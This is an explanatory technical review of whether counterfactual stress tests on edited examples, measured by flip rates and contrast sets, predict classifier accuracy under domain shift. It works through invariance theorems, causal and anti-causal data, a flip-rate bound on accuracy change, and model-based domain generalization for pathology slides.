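# Whether counterfactual stress tests on single examples predict robustness to domain shift

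## Edited test cases, domain shift and what it means for one to predict the other

A counterfactual stress test checks a machine-learning model by changing one aspect of an input and comparing the model's predictions on the original and edited versions. In a chest X-ray, the edit might replace the look of one scanner with that of another; in a restaurant review, it might swap one cuisine for another. Neither change affects whether the patient has pneumonia or the diner was happy, so the prediction should stay the same. Other edits change the correct answer, so the prediction should change too.

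Domain shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is later used on, such as data from another hospital, website or year. Accuracy on such data, called out-of-distribution accuracy, is often worse than accuracy on held-out data from the original source. Measuring it requires labelled examples from the new source. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that these may not exist for a rare disease or a new scanner. This makes it appealing to use edited test cases instead, and since about 2020 several research groups have explored the proposal that a model that performs well on the edits will also perform well under the shift.

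### A review classifier that relies on genre

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained linear classifiers on about 1,700 IMDb film reviews to predict whether the reviewer liked the film. A linear classifier adds up a weight for each word in the review. "Horror" counted heavily towards a negative prediction and "romantic" towards a positive one, although both words name a genre rather than express an opinion.

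Genre is the *nuisance attribute* in this example, an aspect of the input that the analyst thinks should not influence the prediction. It is usually written Z. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) that whether using genre is reasonable depends on the application. Someone who only wants the best guess for one particular website might want the model to use it.

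A *label-preserving edit* changes the nuisance attribute but not the correct label. For example, changing "A slow horror film with a superb last act" to "A slow romantic film with a superb last act" changes the genre, but the review is still positive. A *label-flipping pair* (also called a "near counterfactual" or "contrast pair") consists of two nearly identical inputs with different correct labels. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to produce these by reversing a review's sentiment without unnecessary changes. In a review that described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie", one worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 to 8 stars out of 10, but left the genre unchanged.

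The *flip rate* is the share of examples on which the predicted label changes after a label-preserving edit. For n reviews, with $x_i$ the original, $x_i'$ the edited version and $\hat{y}$ the predicted label,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i')],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. Computing it takes no correct labels, only pairs of predictions. It also caps the damage: since the right answer stays fixed, accuracy on the edited reviews can differ from accuracy on the originals by at most the flip rate. It may differ by much less. If a fifth of the predictions flip, half from right to wrong and half the other way, accuracy does not move at all.

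The ideal behind the flip rate is *counterfactual invariance*. Veitch and colleagues write X(z) for the input as it would have been had the nuisance attribute been z, with everything else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, except perhaps on cases that have probability zero. This condition is stricter than a flip rate of zero on a test set. It covers every review the process could generate, and if f outputs a probability, that probability must stay the same even when a change wouldn't flip the predicted label.

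A hypothetical example shows why edited test cases might be connected with domain shift. Suppose half of the training reviews are of romances and half are of horror films, and that 80% of the romances and 20% of the horror films get a positive rating. One classifier uses only genre, while another uses only opinion words and is assumed to be right 75% of the time regardless of genre.

| | Genre reader | Opinion reader |
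|---|---|---|
| Flip rate under genre edits | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy on data like the training data (genre matches rating in 80% of reviews) | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy where genre and rating are unrelated | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy where the association has reversed (20%) | 20% | 75% |
| Accuracy where the association is stronger (90%) | 90% | 75% |

The model that relies on genre scores higher on ordinary held-out accuracy. Editing the genre reveals this reliance and correctly predicts trouble in two of the three new domains. In the third, shown in the last row, the model gains ten points despite having the worst possible flip rate. The flip rate measures how much a model relies on genre, not how useful genre will be in a new domain.

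Label-flipping pairs also expose the genre reader, because the revised review keeps its genre but takes the opposite label. The genre reader's accuracy would fall from 80% on the originals to 20% on the revisions. Real classifiers use a mixture of cues. A support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) that Kaushik and colleagues trained on the original reviews scored 80.0% on originals and 51.0% on revisions, which is close to chance. BERT, a language model pretrained on far more text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

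### How genre comes to predict the rating

A word like "horror" can carry information about the rating although genre does not cause the verdict. *Confounding* is one way for this to happen: a common cause influences both. Perhaps fans of romantic comedies are more generous to all films than fans of horror are, to take an example from Veitch and colleagues. As a diagram:

genre ← reviewer's taste → rating

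*Selection* works through the way people collect the data. Suppose a dataset admits only films with at least 100 reviews, and that most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do:

genre → inclusion in the data ← rating

Here "horror" would become a sign of a *good* rating, the opposite of what the confounder produced. Both mechanisms can change between websites while the way people express opinions stays the same. Distributions are *causally compatible* if they share a causal graph and label frequencies, and differ only in confounding or selection between the label and the nuisance attribute. The rows of the table above fit that description, since half the reviews in each are positive.

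Many real shifts involve more than a change in how genre relates to ratings. A classifier that moves from film reviews to reviews of kitchen appliances meets new vocabulary and no genres. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) distinguishes *covariate shift*, a change in the distribution of inputs, from *concept shift*, a change in the relation of labels to inputs. Its example of covariate shift is microscope images whose stain colours vary between hospitals. Moving to a site where horror fans are the more generous raters is concept shift, because the same words now go with a different chance of a good rating.

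The direction of the arrow between input and label matters too. In *causal-direction* data the input causes the label. Site users read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful:

text → helpfulness votes

In *anti-causal* data the label causes the input. The reviewer has an opinion of the film, and the opinion shapes the text, as does the genre:

opinion → text ← genre

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) distinguish causal from anti-causal data in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. In their example of anti-causal data, a person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the image. They argue that the mechanism from cause to effect tends to stay the same when the distribution of causes changes. In causal data, where the input causes the label, the probability of a label given an input can therefore stay the same when the mix of inputs changes. In anti-causal data,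 the probability of the input given the label is stable, but a classifier estimates the probability of the label given the input, which shifts whenever the label frequencies do.

Applying the theory requires knowing whether the text caused the sentiment or the sentiment caused the text, and for film reviews the answer is not obvious. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) goes by which variable came first when the data arose, and classes review sentiment as anti-causal, meaning that the sentiment caused the text. If outsiders label a finished text, though, the text comes first and the direction reverses. *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tries to determine the direction for each review, using a rule from psychology that quick judgements reflect an experience's most intense moment and its end. If the star rating is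 closer to the average sentiment of all the sentences, the paper takes the text to have caused the sentiment. If the rating is closer to the average of the peak and the final sentence, it takes the sentiment to have caused the text. On Yelp, 56% of reviews went one way and 44% the other. I would not rely on those percentages, because the rule assigns every review to one direction or the other, and a rule with no information in it could also produce a split near half.

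### Where the question came from

Two papers from 2020 made edited test cases popular in language research. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models by their behaviour. Its invariance tests make edits that should leave the label unchanged and count how often the prediction changes. In one such test, changing a place name in tweets about airlines altered the prediction of Google's commercial sentiment service in 20.8% of cases. CheckList's directional tests make edits that should move the prediction in a known direction. Both kinds of test descend from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks how outputs relate to one another without requiring the correct output for each.

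Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, worked mostly with edits that change the label. Experts made small changes to test examples from ten datasets, and model performance fell by up to 25%. Their strictest measure, contrast consistency, counts a set of neighbouring examples as correct only if the model gets all of them right. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything has a perfect flip rate of zero but fails this measure wherever the labels in a set differ, which is a good reason to use both label-preserving and label-changing edits.

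Neither paper offered its scores as forecasts of accuracy elsewhere. CheckList was meant for finding bugs, and Gardner and colleagues stated that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model's decision boundary is misplaced, but passing does not show that the boundary is correct, because nobody can label every nearby input.

In 2021, Veitch and colleagues described their paper as part of a recent line of work that uses counterfactuals to connect "example-wise" robustness, which stress tests probe, with "distributional-level" robustness, which domain shift probes. They cited three earlier contributions. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, 2020) used label-flipping pairs in a training objective. Robey and colleagues trained image models to ignore learned transformations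 between domains. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues analysed a simple linear model of why edited reviews help, an analysis they acknowledge is speculative.

Recent papers still use these ideas. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) restates one of Veitch's theorems for shifts in the link between a label and the source of the data. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) applies both label-flipping and meaning-preserving edits to language models that grade other models' answers. Current models still have the problem. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), every model tested violated invariance when minimal, uninformative context was added around a fixed sentence.

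### Three claims about passing the test

People who say that passing edited tests is associated with robustness may mean that invariance *guarantees* robustness, that training on counterfactuals *improves* it, or that test scores *predict* it. Evidence for one claim is often weaker evidence for the others than it seems.

Veitch and colleagues prove a guarantee about how a counterfactually invariant predictor performs on a new distribution that is causally compatible with the old one. The guarantee does not cover a classifier with a flip rate of 3%, or a move to reviews of kitchen appliances. A test also cannot establish that a predictor is counterfactually invariant. Zero flips in 500 randomly drawn reviews are compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), and that bound applies only to the kinds of edits that were tested.

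The claim about training concerns an intervention. Researchers add edited examples with flipped labels to the training data (*counterfactually augmented data*) and test whether the resulting model does better in other domains than a model trained without them. It may do better for reasons that have little to do with invariance; the edits might just supply more varied text. Even if the training helps, a model's flip rate may not predict its accuracy in other domains. The training could lower every model's flip rate and raise every model's accuracy in those domains, while the two measures remain unrelated among models trained the same way.

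Testing whether a stress-test score predicts robustness requires a collection of models, each with a score and a measured result in the new domain. The two could correlate because bigger models with more pretraining do better at both. The score would then still help someone choose between models, but training a model to lower its flip rate might not improve its results in the new domain. So a successful prediction does not show that invariance causes robustness, and it does not guarantee that the score will predict results under another shift.

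### Forecasting the direction, the size and the ranking

A stress test might be used to forecast whether performance will rise or fall in the new domain, by how much, or which of several models will hold up best. A flip rate alone cannot show the direction of the change, because it is never negative. To estimate direction or size, researchers usually compare performance on the edited inputs with performance on the originals. Unlike a flip rate, this comparison requires labels, though only for data from the original source.

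Here $s_i$ is the change that the test shows for model i, and $d_i$ is the change in the real new domain. *Directional agreement* is the share of cases in which $s_i$ and $d_i$ have the same sign. *Mean absolute error* is the average of $|s_i - d_i|$, in points. *Rank correlation* measures only how well the test orders the models. One version, Kendall's τ, is the number of model pairs that the test puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means complete reversal. Spearman's version compares the models' positions in the two rankings. *Pearson correlation*, r, also runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points $(s_i, d_i)$ follow a straight line. It equals 1 when the points lie on any rising line, even one far from $s_i = d_i$.

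These measures can easily disagree. Suppose four models lose 2, 4, 6 and 8 points under domain shift. A test that shows losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points has r = 1, τ = 1 and every direction right, but its average error is 2.5 points. Guessing a loss of 5 points for every model gives an average error of only 2 points, though it doesn't rank them. A test that shows gains of 7, 5, 3 and 1 points also has r = 1 and τ = 1, but gets every direction wrong.

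Stammel and colleagues are careful about this: they note that correlation measures association and not absolute agreement, and they report all four quantities. Their results show why that's worth doing. For 18 chest X-ray classifiers that moved between two makes of scanner, the changes on generated images and on real ones had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 but a Kendall's τ of only 0.49. Nine classifiers moved to Philips images, where performance dropped, and nine moved the other way, where it rose. Suppose the test gets that contrast right for every classifier and otherwise orders models by coin toss. Of the 153 possible pairs, it then gets right the 81 that straddle the two groups and breaks even on the remaining 72, for a τ of 81/153, or about 0.53. The observed 0.49 is no better. The 0.93 is therefore good evidence that the test can forecast the direction of a scanner shift, and close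 to no evidence that it can choose between two models bound for the same hospital. (For shifts between male and female patients τ was 0.70, so the scanner result need not hold for other shifts.)

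## What theory guarantees for a model whose predictions survive the edits

No finite test can show that a model's predictions survive every possible edit, but theorists can assume that they do and work out what follows for the model's performance in new domains.

### An exact definition of surviving the edits

The text X of a film review depends on the reviewer's opinion Y, on the film's genre Z and on everything else that shaped the wording, which can go into a single noise term N. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term. Here the equation for the text is

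$$X = g(Y, Z, N).$$

The counterfactual review X(z) = g(Y, z, N) has genre z but the same opinion Y and noise N as the original. Veitch and colleagues call a model f counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of genres z and z′, except in cases with probability zero.

This definition compares each review with its own alternative version, which is stricter than comparing averages. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example with two fair coins, Z and U, and an output that is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. The output is 1 half the time whichever value Z is set to, but switching Z flips every individual output. A classifier that behaved this way would have a flip rate of 100% even though its average output stayed the same.

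The definition also covers more changes than most tests do. X(z) is the whole review the same person would have written, with the same opinion, about a film of another genre, and it might differ from the original in far more than the word "horror".

Veitch and colleagues split the input into three parts by how each part is causally related to Y and Z. The table gives examples for anti-causal data, where the label causes the text, and for causal-direction data, where the text causes the label.

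| Part of the input | Film review (Z is genre, Y is opinion) | Product review (Z is sentiment, Y is helpfulness votes) |
|---|---|---|
| $X_Z^{\perp}$, which Z does not affect | "superb", "tedious" | details of sizing |
| $X_Y^{\perp}$, which has no causal link with Y | "romantic", "horror" | "great shoes" as against "bad shoes" |
| $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, which has causal links with both | "swoon-worthy", if people only say it of romances they liked | length, if enthusiasts write more and readers find long reviews helpful |

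The theory doesn't require assigning actual words to these parts. Veitch and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on $X_Z^{\perp}$, and that this part exists whenever Z is discrete.

It may, however, be empty. Fawkes and Evans show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, invariant functions depend only on variables that Z does not affect. If Z affects every variable, only constants are invariant. The exceptions require exact coincidences among the probabilities and have measure zero among the possible models. So if genre slightly affects every word choice, no useful review classifier is exactly invariant. This is a problem for a theory of exact invariance, and a reason to want a result about models whose predictions occasionally flip, like the one at the end of this section.

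### Which new domains count

Two ideas limit what the theorems cover. Veitch and colleagues speak of a *purely spurious* association when anyone who knows $X_Z^{\perp}$ and Z learns nothing more about Y from the rest of the input. In symbols,

$$X \perp Y \mid (Z, X_Z^{\perp}).$$

If you know that a review contains "superb" and is about a romance, the word "romantic" adds nothing about the reviewer's opinion. A dataset containing "swoon-worthy" fails the condition, because that word is further evidence that the reviewer liked this particular romance.

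The new domain must also be causally compatible with the old one, so that only confounding or selection may change. A site with more horror fans qualifies, and so does a site that drops its minimum number of reviews per film. For anti-causal data, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, write such a family of domains as

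$$p_D(y, z, x) = p(y)\, p_D(z \mid y)\, p(x \mid y, z).$$

The domain D appears only in the middle factor, so only the mix of genres within each opinion changes from one domain to another. How often each opinion occurs stays the same, and so does the way people with a given opinion write about a given genre.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains why the guarantee needs fixed label frequencies when the data is anti-causal. By Bayes' theorem, the best prediction depends on how common each label is, even if the label always produces text in the same way. Suppose "superb" appears in 8% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones. In a domain where half of all reviews are positive, a review containing "superb" has an 80% chance of being positive. In a domain where only a tenth are positive, the chance is 31%. A predictor that is invariant to genre and gives the same probability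 in both domains must therefore be wrong in at least one of them.

### The best invariant model stays the best invariant model

The main guarantee is Veitch and colleagues' Theorem 4.2. Let f* be the predictor with the lowest expected loss in the training domain among all counterfactually invariant predictors, with squared error or cross-entropy as the loss. Then f* also has the lowest expected loss among invariant predictors in any causally compatible domain, provided that one of these sets of conditions holds:

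- The data are anti-causal.
- The data are causal-direction, the association is purely spurious, and it may come from selection but not from confounding.
- The data are causal-direction, the association is purely spurious, it may come from confounding but not from selection, and the effect of $X_Z^{\perp}$ on Y is additive.

Under either loss, the best predictor that uses only $X_Z^{\perp}$ is the average label given $X_Z^{\perp}$, $E[Y \mid X_Z^{\perp}]$. So the theorem holds if this average is the same in both domains. For anti-causal data, Bayes' theorem expresses the average in terms of the label frequencies and the distribution of $X_Z^{\perp}$ given Y. The label frequencies stay fixed by assumption. The distribution stays fixed because, once the opinion is known, the confounder and the selection rule provide no further information about words like "superb". The argument for causal-direction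 data with selection is much the same.

Confounding in causal-direction data is harder to handle, because the confounder acts directly on the label and can change how the stable part of the text relates to it. Product reviews are again an example, with sentiment as the nuisance attribute and helpfulness as the label. Suppose a site sells cameras and socks, camera buyers write happier reviews, and the text doesn't reveal the product. Half the reviews of each product are detailed and half are brief. Camera buyers find 80% of detailed reviews and 20% of brief ones helpful, while sock buyers find 20% of detailed reviews and 80% of brief ones helpful.

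If 90% of the training reviews are about cameras, readers find 74% of the detailed reviews helpful (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%). If only 10% of the reviews in the new domain are about cameras, the figure is 26%. Half of all reviews are helpful in each domain, so the two domains are causally compatible. If a model predicts "helpful" for detailed reviews, changing the sentiment never changes its prediction, so its flip rate is zero, but its accuracy falls from 74% to 26%.

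Additivity rules this out. It requires that

$$Y = g(X_Z^{\perp}) + \tilde{g}(U) + \xi, \qquad E[\xi \mid X_Z^{\perp}] = 0,$$

where U is the confounder and ξ is noise. Detail then raises helpfulness by the same amount whoever is reading, and the confounder merely adds a constant, $E[\tilde{g}(U)]$, to the average label for every review. Since the overall label frequency is the same in both domains, the constant must be as well.

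If the confounder takes only two values, as with cameras and socks, keeping $E[\tilde{g}(U)]$ fixed also fixes how common each value is, which makes the two domains identical. The guarantee for confounded causal-direction data therefore covers an actual shift only when the confounder has at least three values, whose frequencies can change while $E[\tilde{g}(U)]$ stays the same.

### What the theorem leaves out

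Theorem 4.2 concerns the best invariant predictor, but passing a stress test is at most evidence that a model is one of the invariant predictors, and many of those may be inaccurate. For example, one might use opinion words and classify 75% of reviews correctly, while another uses exclamation marks and classifies 52% correctly.

For anti-causal data, a weaker guarantee applies to every counterfactually invariant predictor. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* includes a proof that such a predictor keeps the same expected loss when the link between Y and Z changes but the label frequencies do not. Among reviews that share an opinion, an invariant model's outputs have the same distribution for romances as for horror films, so changing the mix of genres doesn't affect its expected loss. (Veitch and colleagues use the same independence property to design training penalties.) The opinion model therefore stays at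 75% and the exclamation-mark model stays at 52%. This guarantee is about as close as theory comes to the popular idea that passing the test means a model will cope with domain shift, but it only ensures that performance is stable, not that it is good.

Both results also depend on a causal graph that may not fit. Veitch and colleagues say their main limitation is requiring $X_Z^{\perp}$, the part of the input that Z does not affect, to be statistically independent of Z except through the paths in their graphs. If older reviewers write longer sentences and also watch more romances, sentence length will correlate with genre even though genre doesn't cause it, and the training method may discard more information than it needs to. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* raises the opposite concern, that a common cause of $X_Z^{\perp}$ and Y could make the stable part look more informative than it is. It also acknowledges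 that in text it may be impossible to separate the features that indicate the label from those that correlate with the nuisance attribute.

### When invariance is the safest choice and when it wastes information

Theorem 4.2 compares invariant predictors with one another. A developer would also like to know whether to prefer the best of them to a model that uses genre. Veitch and colleagues treat this as a worst-case problem. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of all domains causally compatible with the training domain. The minimax predictor is the one whose worst loss over that set is smallest:

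$$f^*_{\text{minimax}} = \arg\min_f \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q[L(Y, f(X))].$$

Under their Theorem 4.4, the best invariant predictor is not always minimax. It is minimax if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and P(Z, Y) satisfies *overlap*. Overlap means that no value of Z determines the label. For example, if the data contain praised romances, they must also contain romances with some other rating.

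To see why, suppose a model uses the word "romantic" and beats the invariant model in some domain. It gains on certain combinations of genre and rating, such as praised romances and panned horror films. Because of overlap, panned romances and praised horror films also exist. A selection rule could fill a new compatible domain with those, where the model would do worse than the invariant one. The same can happen with any purely spurious cue that helps a model in one compatible domain.

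The argument fails if some of the text depends on both genre and opinion. Veitch and colleagues use an example in which Y and Z are binary and the entire input is AND(Y, Z). Suppose a model's only input is whether "swoon-worthy" appears in a review, and the word appears exactly when the film is a romance and the reviewer liked it. Changing the genre of a positive review adds or removes the word, so an invariant model must give the same answer with and without it, which means the same answer for every review. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, that model is right 50% of the time. A model that predicts "positive" when the word appears and "negative" otherwise is right on every negative review and every positive review of a romance. Its accuracy is 85% if romances make up 70% of the positive reviews, and 55% if they make up 10%. Although this model fails the stress test badly,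 it beats the invariant model in every compatible domain that has any positive reviews of romances.

Puli and colleagues construct a subtler case, in which the nuisance attribute is useful because it indicates how reliable another cue is. Suppose the phrase "stomach-turning" appears in 90% of negative romance reviews and 10% of positive ones, but in half of horror reviews regardless of opinion. A good model would rely on the phrase for romances and make uncertain predictions for horror. An invariant model can't do this, because its predictions must have the same distribution in both genres. Since the phrase carries no information in horror reviews, the model can't extract information from it in romance reviews either. Puli and colleagues prove that in their version of this family, the best representation that depends on the nuisance attribute is at least as good as every independent one in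 all domains, and strictly better in at least one.

Even when a cue is purely spurious, minimax performance is worth a loss of accuracy elsewhere only if something like the worst case might happen. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) studies a related trade-off for models restricted to the causes of the outcome. In its example, the outcome is Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, but of the two causes only C₂ is recorded. Another variable, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, does not cause Y but serves as a proxy for the missing C₁. When every cause and noise term has variance 1, the best model that uses C₂ alone has a mean squared error of 2, and the best model that uses both C₂ and X has an error of 1.5. If the new domain adds extra noise to X, the model with the proxy still has the lower error as long as the variance of the added noise is below 2.

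Zuo and Wang conclude that no fixed choice of variables is best for every shift. They propose using unlabelled data from the new domain to judge whether the proxy still seems reliable. That seems a better default than always requiring invariance, at least where such data exist and the proxy was unreliable in some of the training domains.

### From a flip rate to a change in accuracy

Real models are rarely invariant. The edits flip their predictions on, say, 3% or 20% of examples, and the theorems above do not cover such models. The derivation here is not from any of those papers. It covers anti-causal data with a binary nuisance attribute, fixed label frequencies, and a fixed way of writing for each combination of opinion and genre.

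Let Z = 1 for romances and Z = 0 for horror films. Write $a_z(y)$ for the share of reviews with true label y that the model gets right when the genre is set to z:

$$a_z(y) = P(f(X(z)) = y \mid Y = y).$$

In the anti-causal graph, once the opinion is known, the genre that a review happens to have is unrelated to the noise that shaped its wording. So $a_z(y)$ is also the model's accuracy on actual reviews with label y and genre z. Accuracy in the training domain P is the average over both genres and all labels:

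$$\text{Acc}_P = \sum_y P(y)\,\big[\,a_0(y) + P(Z{=}1 \mid y)\,(a_1(y) - a_0(y))\,\big].$$

The new domain Q has the same P(y), $a_0(y)$ and $a_1(y)$. Subtracting one accuracy from the other leaves

$$\text{Acc}_Q - \text{Acc}_P = \sum_y P(y)\,\Delta(y)\,\big(a_1(y) - a_0(y)\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = Q(Z{=}1 \mid y) - P(Z{=}1 \mid y).$$

Now let φ(y) be the flip rate among examples with label y. The two versions of a review can differ in correctness only if the prediction differs, so $|a_1(y) - a_0(y)|$ is at most φ(y). Hence

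$$|\text{Acc}_Q - \text{Acc}_P| \;\le\; \sum_y P(y)\,|\Delta(y)|\,\varphi(y).$$

The change in accuracy is therefore at most the size of the shift times the flip rate, averaged over labels. If the flip rate is zero, accuracy does not change, which agrees with the stability result for invariant models.

For example, suppose genre matches rating (romance with positive, horror with negative) in 70% of the training reviews and 30% of the new ones, for positive and negative reviews alike. Then |Δ(y)| is 0.4 for both labels. If the flip rate is 20%, accuracy can change by at most 0.4 × 20% = 8 points, so a model with 85% accuracy in training would have between 77% and 93% on the new reviews. If the change in the association is unknown, |Δ(y)| could be as large as 0.7, and the limit is 14 points.

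The next table shows the effect of the same shift, from 70% to 30%, on five simple classifiers when half the reviews are positive. The results for the "stomach-turning" classifier are calculated on the assumption that, when the genre changes, whether the phrase appears is redrawn at random.

| What the classifier uses | Flip rate | Largest change the bound allows | Actual accuracy, before and after |
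|---|---|---|---|
| Genre only | 100% | 40 points | 70%, then 30% |
| "Swoon-worthy" | 50% | 20 points | 85%, then 65% |
| "Stomach-turning" | 50% | 20 points | 70%, then 70% |
| Opinion words, right 75% of the time in both genres | 0% | 0 points | 75%, then 75% |
| Nothing (always answers "positive") | 0% | 0 points | 50%, then 50% |

The genre and "swoon-worthy" classifiers lose as much as the bound allows, so no tighter bound is possible from the same information. But the flip rate only limits the loss and doesn't predict it. The "swoon-worthy" and "stomach-turning" classifiers have the same flip rate but perform very differently after the shift. The "stomach-turning" classifier loses 16 points on positive reviews as they move from romance to horror, and gains 16 on negative reviews as they move from horror to romance.

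The constant classifier in the last row passes every stress test that uses label-preserving edits, and its accuracy is the frequency of the label it always gives. On balanced reviews that's 50%. If 1% of patients have a disease, a classifier that calls everyone healthy is right 99% of the time and its predictions never flip, but it misses every case. So a zero flip rate is compatible with any level of accuracy. Constant classifiers can also arise in practice. When Veitch and colleagues made one of their training penalties too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input.

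A flip rate is of little use for choosing between models unless their accuracy is also known. Suppose one model has 90% accuracy and a 20% flip rate, and another has 80% accuracy and no flips. Under a shift of 0.4, the first can't drop below 82%, so it's the better choice even though it fails the test more often. If the association swings from 90% to 10%, a shift of 0.8, the first could drop to 74%, below the second's 80%, so the second is worth considering.

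There is a catch, which is that the same assumptions make the stress test partly redundant. Since $a_z(y)$ is the accuracy on ordinary reviews with label y and genre z, a developer whose held-out data record both can measure all four accuracies directly, put them into the formula and get the exact change for any Δ. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* offers a practical version of this, resampling labelled test data to strengthen, weaken or reverse the association. Edited examples are more valuable when some combination of label and genre is too rare to measure, or when the labels are missing. (The overall flip rate needs no labels, and it is enough for the bound if |Δ(y)| is the same for every label.)

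The bound will be too low if the edits miss features the model relies on. For example, edits that swap "romantic" for "horror" but leave actors' names alone will underestimate the flip rate of a model that also relies on the names. The bound also assumes that label frequencies stay the same. A model that never flips but gets 95% of positive reviews and 75% of negative ones right has 85% accuracy when the two are equally common, and 77% when only a tenth are positive. This 8-point loss is as large as the earlier example allowed for a model that flips on a fifth of its inputs. If people in the new domain write differently about the same genres and opinions, $a_0(y)$ and $a_1(y)$ themselves change, and the flip rate doesn't limit how far accuracy can fall.

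## Theory that treats a new domain as a transformation of the same inputs

A hospital that stains tissue in its own way changes the look of every slide, whatever the diagnosis. The theory in the previous section describes that kind of shift poorly, because it attributes a new domain to a changed link between the label and the nuisance attribute. In Model-Based Domain Generalization (MBDG), Robey and colleagues instead assume that a new hospital's slides contain the same kinds of cells as the old ones, and that the images differ only because something has transformed them.

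Their running example is Camelyon17-WILDS, a benchmark of small patches cut from images of tissue slides. A classifier has to decide whether each patch contains a tumour, and each hospital is a domain.

### From a worst case over hospitals to a rule about single images

Let X be an underlying image, Y its label and e a hospital, with $X^e$ and $Y^e$ the image and label as they occur at that hospital. Robey and colleagues assume that a function G, the *domain transformation model*, turns underlying images into each hospital's images, so that $X^e$ has the same distribution as G(X, e). They also assume that the transformation leaves the chance of a tumour alone:

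$$P(Y = y \mid X = x) = P(Y^e = y \mid X^e = G(x, e)).$$

A stain so faint that tumours and healthy tissue came out identical would break this assumption.

The aim is a classifier f that does as well as possible at its worst hospital:

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} E\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big].$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ includes hospitals from which nobody has any slides, so nobody can compute this maximum directly.

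Proposition 4.3 rewrites the loss at a single hospital. That loss is an average over images and, for each image, over its possible labels. Since the images at hospital e are distributed like G(X, e), the average can run over underlying images that G has restained. Each restained image has the same label probabilities as the original, so the original's label can stand in for the new one. This gives

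$$E\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big] = E\big[\ell(f(G(X, e)), Y)\big].$$

The left side requires labelled slides from hospital e, while the right side requires only the underlying slides, their labels and G. This is close to the best case for stress testing, because if you restain labelled slides with the correct G, accuracy on the edited slides *is* accuracy at the new hospital. But the forecast is perfect by assumption, and all the uncertainty is now about whether G is correct.

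Proposition 4.5 then considers only classifiers that are *G-invariant*, meaning that f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every hospital e and almost every x. For such a classifier, f(X) can replace f(G(X, e)) in the loss. The hospital then drops out of the formula, every hospital has the same loss, and the maximum has nothing left to choose between. The problem becomes

$$\min_f E\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = f(G(x, e)) \text{ for almost every } x \text{ and all } e.$$

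This is an ordinary average loss with a constraint on individual examples, and the constraint is exactly what a label-preserving stress test checks.

The paper's proof assumes that a given image x has the same chance, h(x), of showing a tumour whichever hospital produced it. Restaining then leaves this chance unchanged, h(G(x, e)) = h(x), so an ideal classifier based on h is already G-invariant, though the proposition doesn't show this. Requiring invariance therefore discards no useful information here, unlike in the "swoon-worthy" example. The assumption is strong, because it requires that no hospital's stain makes healthy cells look the way tumours look elsewhere.

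For models whose predictions sometimes flip, the earlier flip-rate bound applies with |Δ(y)| = 1, because every slide moves from the old stain to the new one. A model with 85% accuracy and a 3% flip rate under G(·, e) must therefore score between 82% and 88% at hospital e. Ordinary held-out data can't replace the edited slides here because no held-out slide has the new stain, though it often could under a changed association.

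### Learning G and training with it

For some domains G is a known formula. If the domains are rotations of an image, G rotates it by the angle e. Robey and colleagues thought a formula for stain variation would be very hard to find, so they learned G with MUNIT, an existing image-translation network. MUNIT splits an image into its content and a "style code", and can redraw the content with a different code. They trained it on the pooled images from the training hospitals, without labels. Drawing a random code gives a new version of a slide, ideally with a different stain and the same cells. They used no images from the test hospital, so the method relies on the learned variation being broad enough to cover that hospital's stain.

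Exact invariance is hard to impose on a neural network, so the algorithm only requires the average distance between predictions on the original and restained images to stay below a small margin γ. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each training step works as follows:

1. Generate a restained version of every image in the batch.
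2. Compute the usual classification loss on the originals, and the average distance D between the two sets of predictions.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce loss + λD.
4. Add η(D − γ) to λ, where η is a step size, without letting λ drop below zero.

The weight λ sets how heavily training penalises inconsistency. It rises while D exceeds the margin and falls once D is below it. Step 3 is the primal step and step 4 is the dual step. D is a soft measure related to the flip rate, so the model is in effect being trained on the stress test.

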